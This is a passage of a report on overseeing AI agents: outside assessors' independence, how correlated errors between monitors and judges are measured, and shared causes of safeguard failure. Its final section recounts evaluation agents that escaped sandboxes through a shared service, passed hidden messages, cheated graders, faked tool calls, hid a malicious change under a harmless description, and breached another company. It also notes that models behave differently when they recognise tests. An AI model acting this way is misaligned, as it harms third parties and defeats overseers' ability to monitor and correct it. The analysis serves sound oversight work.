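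Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

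Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another set of terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to at least one internal-only model but are not allowed to publish results about it. This restriction is serious if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them even if the public does not.

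METR's four-company report had different limits. The companies could not veto it, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and left. METR says it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it disputed. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these limits makes the report easier to interpret.

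Some assessments leave the developer with even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that predated Anthropic's October announcement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the public might never have heard of a vetoed review, so favourable reviews on these terms should carry less weight than they would if the developer had no veto.

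### Who chooses the assessor

OpenAI chose its four assessors. It also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. A developer has good reasons to screen assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest, but this power could also let it favour those who are easy to work with. Transluce partly addresses this by accepting no payment and promising to publish which requests OpenAI refused. Goodfire's role is less independent because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

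*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

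Gyges is right that outside assessors lack authority over developers, and comparing them with bank supervisors is too generous. But an assessor can discover something useful without the power to stop a developer. METR, for example, found vulnerabilities in both companies' monitors. Its social ties give more reason to doubt its reassurances than its criticisms, since a friendly assessor has little motive to invent faults.

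Staffing is a constraint on outside assessment. Six people for four months is a substantial commitment for Apollo, but that is a small team for examining the training and internal use of frontier models. Money may be less of a constraint than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A larger budget can pay for more assessors, but they still need the developer's permission to get access.

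More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for several assessors at each developer. The assessors would have editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. They would also have protection from retaliation, secure funding and the same access as highly privileged employees. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that it describes as "not comparable" to employee-level access, which suggests that even a well-informed assessor has little bargaining power.

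Government involvement has not settled who qualifies as an independent assessor. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessment firm could even help design a developer's controls and then approve them.

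Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but the gap exists regardless. Whom to trust is also a political dispute. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded and staffed work on AI risk. Replacing them with conventional auditors would address that complaint but could leave an assessment without people who understand how models fail. Desai thinks assessments need both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

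A company that commissions an assessment of its own refund agent can avoid some of these problems. Its board, rather than the team that runs the agent, can choose the assessor and agree on the fee in advance. The assessor can then draw the sample from the payment provider's records and report its findings directly to the board, along with any requests for access that the team refused.

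## Measuring whether checks fail together

A company with a gate, a monitor and a supervisor can measure how often each one misses a bad refund, but it can't tell from those rates alone how many bad refunds get past all three. That number also depends on the error correlation, which is how strongly two checks tend to be wrong on the same cases. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the errors are independent.

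### From correlation to joint misses

If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is how much correlation adds to that rate. For two checks that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root in the second term is 0.09.

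| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of one check's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second check still stops more than half of what the first lets through, but the company has more than four times the joint misses it would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

Two checks can't both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checks with miss rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both checks miss the same 0.5% of cases, but that share can be as high as 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either check's accuracy.

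When the miss rates differ, the ceiling also limits the correlation, so a low correlation can be misleading. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the classifier missed 11.0% of the planted commands, the human testers missed 86.4%, and both missed 10.4%. The testers therefore caught hardly any of the classifier's misses, yet the correlation is less than 0.1, which looks close to independence. With those miss rates, it could not have exceeded 0.14. A company should therefore report the joint miss rate and both individual rates, and use the correlation to help explain them.

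### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Checks can make the same errors because they share something concrete, such as a faulty customer record, but also when different people build them separately and nothing obvious connects them.

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, every version runs on the same input, and the majority decides the output. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

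Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran every version on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

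The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the 1,255 cases.

In some pairs, one version failed on almost every case that the other did. One version failed on 97 of the million cases. Another, from the other university, was right 99.8% of the time but failed on 94 of those 97, so as a check on the first version it would have caught only three errors. The correlation between the two was only about 0.2, because the second version also failed on 2,203 other cases.

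About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, programmers checked for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Shared faults didn't always lead to shared failures. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this fault made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times.

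Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that redundancy still helped on average. When Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single version. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

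### Why hard cases produce shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why we should expect separately built programs to fail together. The same argument applies to checks. Let θ(x), the difficulty of case x, be the share of all the checks a company might have built that would miss that case.

1. Choose two checks independently. Each misses case x with probability θ(x), so both miss it with probability θ(x)².
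2. Average over all cases. The miss rate of one check is the mean of θ, and the joint miss rate is the mean of θ².
3. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so:

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Averaged over the pairs a company might have built, two separately built checks will therefore fail together on any realistic set of cases more often than they would if their failures were independent.

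Suppose two teams each build a check for bad refunds without talking to each other. 90% of bad refunds are ordinary ones that 5% of possible checks would miss, and 10% are hard ones that 55% would miss. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. The rate at which both checks miss the same bad refund is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.25.

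This happens because the refunds a check misses are more likely to be hard. Hard refunds are 10% of all bad refunds but 55% of those the first check misses, so the second check receives a much harder set than the full set, on which it misses 10%. The same problem limits further checks. In this example, a third check lowers the joint miss rate to 1.7% and a fifth lowers it to 0.5%, compared with 0.1% and 0.001% if the checks were independent. By then nearly all the remaining refunds are hard, and each new check catches only 45% of those.

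### Checks that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same development process produces both checks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions built by different methods, each with its own difficulty for every case:

joint miss rate = (average for A × average for B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

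The covariance is positive if both methods are more likely to fail on the same cases. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the two fail together less often than they would if they were independent. The next table uses invented rates for a model that reads the ticket and a program that compares the ledger with the instruction.

| Kind of bad refund | Share of bad refunds | Missed by the model | Missed by the program | Missed by both |
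|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Needs a long calculation | 10% | 55% | 5% | 2.75% |
| Bank reversal mentioned only in the customer's message | 10% | 5% | 55% | 2.75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.75% |

Each check still misses 10%, but the joint miss rate is 0.75%, slightly below the 1% for independent errors.

Even when the covariance is positive, using different methods has some advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case in this situation. If two methods are equally good, mixing them should on average do at least as well as using one of them twice. This is a good reason to combine checks that work differently, though a particular pair may still fail on the same cases. Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers probably can't estimate the difficulty of each case for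 a new system, because that would take many separately built versions. They conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system itself.

Keeping development teams apart can also do harm. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps expose errors in the requirements. Similarly, if a company stops the team building its gate from talking to the team building its monitor, both may implement the same mistake in the refund policy.

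### Nine judges, about two votes

Language models from different companies resemble separately built versions of a program, but their errors can still be correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

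Kohli converts this into effective votes, the number of independent votes that would average out errors equally well, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges. At a correlation of 0.391, adding judges would never give the panel more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

All nine judge models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on less than one item in 1,000. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%, though a company needs an answer key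 to identify the best judge.

Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, with 1.93 effective votes between them. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity is unlikely to be the main explanation. The panel had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed right answers in which judges choose the better of two responses.

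Effective votes describe how well averaging works, but they don't give the joint miss rate. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. Treating the panel as 2.18 independent judges would predict that they are all wrong on 8.6% of items, but the actual figure was 5.1%. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more checks fail together either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also notes this. Suppose three checks each miss ten of 100 bad refunds, and every pair shares four misses. The same four refunds may get past all three checks, or none may, so the joint misses have to be counted directly.

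### Changing the model family, or reading activations

A company might hope to reduce shared errors by choosing its second model from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. They measured the joint miss rate, which is how often two models both accepted a false claim.

They read each model's judgement in several ways, including two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. A logistic probe fits a weight to each activation, as the probe in the earlier refund example does.

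| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Changing families lowered the correlation with both probes, but the joint miss rate fell by less than a percentage point with one and rose slightly with the other. About half of the joint miss rate comes from the first term of the formula, the product of the two miss rates, which doesn't depend on the correlation. Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company would probably gain much more by testing several pairs and keeping the best than by insisting on a second supplier.

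A different company's model can still be the better reviewer of an agent's work, because models are biased towards their own work. Gorbett and colleagues didn't test that bias, since neither model in a pair had written the claims.

The study also compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both accepted the same share of claims. Pairs of mass-mean probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of text answers. Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy:

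| | Text answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| Part due to the two miss rates | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Joint miss rate | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The error correlation was 0.25 for the text answers and 0.28 for the probes, so reading activations did not make the models' errors more independent. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without such training or written reasoning. The figures also compare only probes with probes and text answers with text answers. They don't show how often a probe would fail together with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, which is a pairing companies are more likely to use.

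### A lower bound without an answer key

Measuring a joint miss rate normally takes an answer key, which a company doesn't have for live refunds. Agreement between two checks is a poor substitute, because they also agree when they make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum rate of shared error without knowing any of the answers:

1. Write claims in pairs so that exactly one of each pair is true, such as "charge 102 is a duplicate" and "charge 102 is not a duplicate".
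2. Put each claim to both checks separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both checks accept both claims. One of the two claims must be false, so both checks have accepted a false claim.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. The joint miss rate on false claims is at least this high.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and both checks accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves, which establishes a joint miss rate of at least 6%. In the other four, both checks accept the false claim and reject the true one. Without knowing which claim is true, we can't distinguish those four from correct agreement, so the method can't establish the full 10%. It can't give a useful upper limit either, since every agreement might be a shared mistake.

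With the models' bias towards "yes" removed, the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% of those from probes. A high bound is a clear warning, but a low one offers little reassurance, particularly for checks trained to answer consistently. The guarantee also depends on well-formed pairs. If the company mistakenly writes a pair in which both claims are true, accepting both is correct and the bound is too high.

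Afrin and Shihab prove a related limit for judges that give numerical scores. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their scores match those for a response that really is that much better. Analyzing the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so finding the error requires an outside measure of quality. For a refund, this could be the bank's records or a person's investigation.

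### More capable models make more similar mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and counted models as more alike if they chose the same wrong option than if they chose different wrong options. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar to each other, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

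Similarity also affected how models judged each other. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Better models may produce fewer joint misses even if their errors become more correlated, because their individual miss rates fall. Suppose two checks improve from a 30% miss rate to 10% while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Their joint miss rate falls from 15.3% to 5.5%. Multiplying the individual miss rates, which assumes the checks fail independently, would give 9% before and 1% after. That estimate is too low by a factor of 1.7 before the improvement and 5.5 after it.

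The trend comes from models available in early 2025. It is unknown whether it has continued, and the answer is important to anyone planning to add more model reviewers.

### What these tasks leave unknown about agents

Models in these studies classified short sentences, judged fixed claims, answered multiple-choice questions or compared two responses. But a monitor for a refund agent has to find one bad step in a long trace, and it may be able to look things up. Kohli expects that correlation could differ for code review and open-ended work. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another model's writing.

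The studies also compare checks of the same kind, so they don't measure how failures correlate between a ledger comparison and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, or between a probe and a human auditor. Littlewood and Miller's model gives a reason to hope that these correlations are lower. Anthropic's comparison of testers with its classifier is a rare measurement across different kinds of check on an agent's actions, but it covers only one type of failure and unusually inattentive reviewers.

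Nobody in these studies was trying to get past both checks at once, either. A fraudster who can keep trying is in effect searching for errors that the checks share, and so is an agent that generates many versions of an action and submits the one that scores best. Afrin and Shihab show that averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove a shared error and that such a search can exploit it.

Correlations of 0.25 to 0.45 are a sensible starting assumption for two language models until a company has its own figures. They are too uncertain to support a claim that a particular agent is safe.

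### Measuring joint misses on seeded cases

A company can measure its own joint miss rate with seeded cases, which are bad actions that it plants on purpose and whose right verdict it knows:

1. Choose one type of claim, such as "right result", and include only checks that should be able to detect its failure.
2. Collect bad refunds from several sources, such as past incidents, the agent's own mistakes, staff and outside testers. The people who built the checks shouldn't write all the cases, because they may overlook the same things again.
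3. Mix in good refunds to measure false alarms, and run everything in a copy of the system that can't pay out.
4. Run every check on every refund, even after another check has flagged it. A live system that stops at the first flag never records what the later checks would have decided.
5. Re-examine every seeded refund that all the checks accepted. If somebody mislabelled a good refund as bad, it will count as a shared miss although every check was right.
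6. Count the misses for each check and for all of them together, separately for each kind of failure.

Suppose a company plants 400 refunds with wrong results and runs a monitor and a ledger comparison on all of them.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Monitor misses | Ledger comparison misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent within this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | 200 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
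| Wrong amount | 120 | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bank had already reversed the charge | 80 | 24 | 22 | 16 | 6.6 |
| All | 400 | 40 | 48 | 18 | 8.0 |

The monitor missed 10% of the 400 refunds, the ledger comparison missed 12%, and both missed the same 18 refunds, or 4.5%. If their misses were independent, both checks would be expected to miss only about five refunds, or 1.2%. The correlation between their misses is 0.34, and the ledger comparison caught only 22 of the monitor's 40 misses.

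The last column helps separate two explanations for the joint misses, differences in difficulty and a shared cause. Bank reversals are harder for both checks, which raises the expected number of joint misses from about five to eight. The other ten observed joint misses come almost entirely from the reversals, where the checks failed on the same refunds far more often than expected from their miss rates for that group. Difficulty may also vary among the reversals, but a shared cause is a good explanation to investigate first.

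The overall joint miss rate depends on the mix of cases. If reversals made up 5% of live bad refunds instead of 20%, and wrong charges made up 60%, the same results would imply a rate of about 1.6%. The company should therefore publish the rate for each kind of failure and weight the total by its best estimate of the live mix. The result also depends on how people construct the cases, as a single monitor's miss rate does.

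Small samples limit what the company can claim. With 18 joint misses in 400 cases, the true rate for this mix could plausibly be from about 3% to 7%. Even with no joint misses, the upper limit would be about 0.75%, by the 3/n rule used for audits. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates aircraft need. A company that multiplies several miss rates to get "one in a billion" relies on an assumption it has no practical way to test.

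The company should repeat the measurement when it changes the agent, either check, or the data they read, and should include some cases that nobody has used to tune the checks. Someone should also read the 16 reversals that got past both checks, since the count doesn't show what evidence both checks lacked.

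## Finding the shared causes and the holes no check covers

Suppose someone reads the 16 reversals that got past both checks and finds that in every one, the bank's reversal appeared only in the payment provider's dispute system. Neither the monitor nor the ledger comparison had access to that system, so rewriting the monitor's instructions wouldn't help, and a third check without access would probably miss the same refunds.

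Seeded cases expose a gap like this only if somebody thinks to plant the right ones. A company can also look for gaps by listing which claims each check can establish and what it depends on.

### Which claims each kind of check covers

The table below is for a single refund and assumes that every check works as designed.

| Claim | Outcome checks | Policy gate | Logs, signatures, attestation | Second model | Reasoning and probes | People |
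|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right system | Nothing | Nothing | Confirms | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Authority | Evidence | Confirms | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| True record | Evidence | Evidence | Confirms | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Right result | Confirms | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| No side effects | Confirms | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Nothing | Evidence |
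| Right purpose | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence | Evidence |

Every "confirms" still depends on the conditions given earlier for that check, such as a gate that no payment can bypass.

The "right system" row has the least support. A company that rents a model without attestation or recomputation has no evidence that it is getting the right system, because a cheaper substitute that handles the refund correctly would pass every other check. The "right purpose" row has two entries, but neither confirms the claim. One depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning, and the other depends largely on assessors having access to the developer's training records, which a company that only rents the model can't arrange.

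A full row can also mislead. The "Right result" row has an entry in every column, yet all six kinds of check could pass a refund to a customer whose bank had already reversed the charge. Writing the source of each check's facts in its cell would help. If four cells in a row list the same ledger, the company has much less protection than the row suggests.

The table also leaves out what agents do as a group. Fifty agents could each make one authorised, correct-looking refund to an account that belongs to the same fraudster. A company that runs many agents needs at least one check that compares their actions, for example by looking for repeated payees.

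### Six causes that can disable several checks

| Shared cause | Example | Checks that fail together | Checks that may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty specification | The policy compares each payment with $250, not the total refunded on the charge | Gate and its proof, outcome conditions, reviewer | An auditor who asks what the policy was for |
| One log feeding several checks | The harness never logs a $300 refund | Monitor, reviewer, audits drawn from the log | Ledger comparison, provider's list |
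| One base model as agent and reviewer | Both misread the ticket in the same way | Reviewer, monitor, tests the model wrote | Gate, recomputation, human audit |
| Permissions that let the agent reach its checker | The agent's credential can also change the approvals table or the monitor's settings | Every check that the credential can alter | Provider's records, checks with separate credentials |
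| Behaviour that changes under test | The agent behaves well when it recognises a test | Tests before use, outside assessments that rely on tests | Gate and outcome checks on live refunds |
| Work running where nothing watches | A test copy of the agent still holds the live payment credential | All the company's own checks | The provider and the customer's bank |

A company can look for shared causes of failure by recording who wrote each check's specification, which records the check reads, which model it uses, which credentials can alter it, and which work it doesn't cover. Any answer that two checks have in common is a possible shared cause. The company can then break the shared item on purpose in a copy of the system. For example, if it deletes one refund from the harness's log and only the ledger comparison detects the deletion, the other checks count as one layer for that kind of fault.

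That exercise is less useful when an agent's behaviour changes under test, because the measurement is then faulty. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models had started to cheat more and to work out when evaluators were testing them. Some testers also reported getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. If an agent behaves better in tests than in use, the company will underestimate how often it misbehaves, and any calculation based on that figure will be too optimistic.

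Unwatched work is also hard to find by testing the checks, because nobody tests a system they have forgotten. The company would do better to start from the harm. It can list every credential able to move money, then find every program that holds one.

### What a similar table shows about training methods

In October 2025, Dung and Mai drew up a table of this kind, checking seven techniques meant to make AI models safe through training or design against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

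| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| The model learns early on to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow bad habit, such as insecure code, causes wider misconduct | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
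| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

Three of the techniques take few enough resources to fit easily into current practice: training a model on people's ratings, on another model's ratings, or on labels from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Dung and Mai say this is because the techniques share a training pipeline and rely on judging being easier than doing.

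The gaps in debate and representation engineering overlap much less. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activations linked to a concept such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that could defeat both.

The counts are rough. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and their table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, according to the table, a technique called iterated amplification is not at risk from feigned good behaviour or collusion, but the text describes both as risks.

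The study is only an analogy for checks on an agent's actions, because it covers methods that shape what a model tends to do and deliberately leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations. If training fails, a ledger comparison can still catch the wrong refund. A company can also plant bad refunds and count how many its checks miss, but nobody can yet test whether debate still works on a superhuman model.

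One recommendation does carry over. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique whose failures overlap little with those of existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose a company's first check misses 10% of bad refunds, and the company can afford one more check. Check B also misses 10% overall, but it misses 60% of those the first check lets through. Check C misses 30% overall and 30% of those the first check lets through. The first check and B together miss 6% of bad refunds, while the first check and C miss 3%, so C is the better choice even though it misses more on its own.

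### Changes that would weaken several checks at once

Shared causes can also appear later, as the models change. Taylor and colleagues list ways in which oversight may weaken, grouped by source of evidence, such as reasoning text or internal activations. Someone choosing a set of checks would find it more useful to know how many checks each change would affect.

| Possible change | Checks it would weaken |
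|---|---|
| Models do more reasoning without writing it down | Monitors that read reasoning, auditors who read traces, investigations after an incident |
| Models recognise tests and behave differently | Tests before use, outside assessments, measured rates of misbehaviour |
| Agents store memories or exchange messages as lists of numbers instead of text | Monitors, reviewers and auditors that read the trace |
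| Models keep updating their weights between sessions | Attestation, tests before use, probes, measured miss rates |
| Agents take on tasks that people can't judge | Human audits, specifications, labels for probes, answer keys for seeded cases |

The changes come from Taylor's summary of the report, but matching them to checks on actions requires judgement. The fourth change looks especially disruptive. If a model's weights change after every session, the company can no longer compare them with the hash of the version it approved, which is the only useful entry in the "right system" row. It could approve each new version automatically, but its tests, probes and miss rates would then apply to a model that no longer exists.

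These changes are uncertain. For example, the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason internally instead of in text will become dominant. Models' ability to recognise tests is a more immediate concern, and Taylor says it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

A gate and a ledger comparison would still mostly work after the first four changes, because neither depends on understanding the model. The fifth could weaken them too, since somebody still has to write down what a good result looks like. Taylor also calls incident response, logging and the ability to reproduce an agent's behaviour neglected areas. They are worth funding early, because a company can't recover records it didn't keep.

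### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case of several safeguards failing together. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 later joined the attack.

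Isolation between agents and isolation from the internet both depended on one internal service, which the agents used to install software. They found ways to use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. A weakness in this service therefore undermined both protections, which would have looked separate on a diagram.

The grading was also weaker than it appeared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating but kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The agents broke into another company largely to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so it would have accepted an answer found by cheating.

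Several other safeguards were missing because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. It ran the evaluation without its usual safety classifiers, production instructions or automatic reviewer. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. The protections were therefore weakest where OpenAI was testing dangerous abilities. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

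OpenAI's own staff and tools did notice signs of trouble before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance was still not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the evaluation and the agents' message board | Responders advised that the run need not stop |
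| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Evidence linked its agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

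The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act matters more for anyone designing checks. The people who received the June alert correctly identified its source and then let the run continue, so another monitor might only have produced another alert.

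This also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this behaviour after studying the incident, so the result probably overstates how good the monitor is. METR's investigation didn't cover safeguards, so it doesn't test the claim. A new rule for responders may matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

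The weak isolation in May probably also helped produce an agent that was harder to contain in July. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while an earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and communicating without permission.

### Investigating with the same records and the same model

METR had to reconstruct the incident from transcripts that included tool calls the agents had faked, although the only fakes it found were small, obvious tests of the technique. To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any company with two records of the same events can run this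 check, but METR received both records from OpenAI, so its figure depends partly on what OpenAI supplied.

The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR used about $400,000 of computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. METR caught that example but can't rule out that the model misled it elsewhere. A second analysis by another developer's model would have reduced the overlap, though the two models might still have made some of the same mistakes.

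METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered telling a person what was going on. It found three to six, and none of them did. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but an unreported refusal doesn't protect anyone else.

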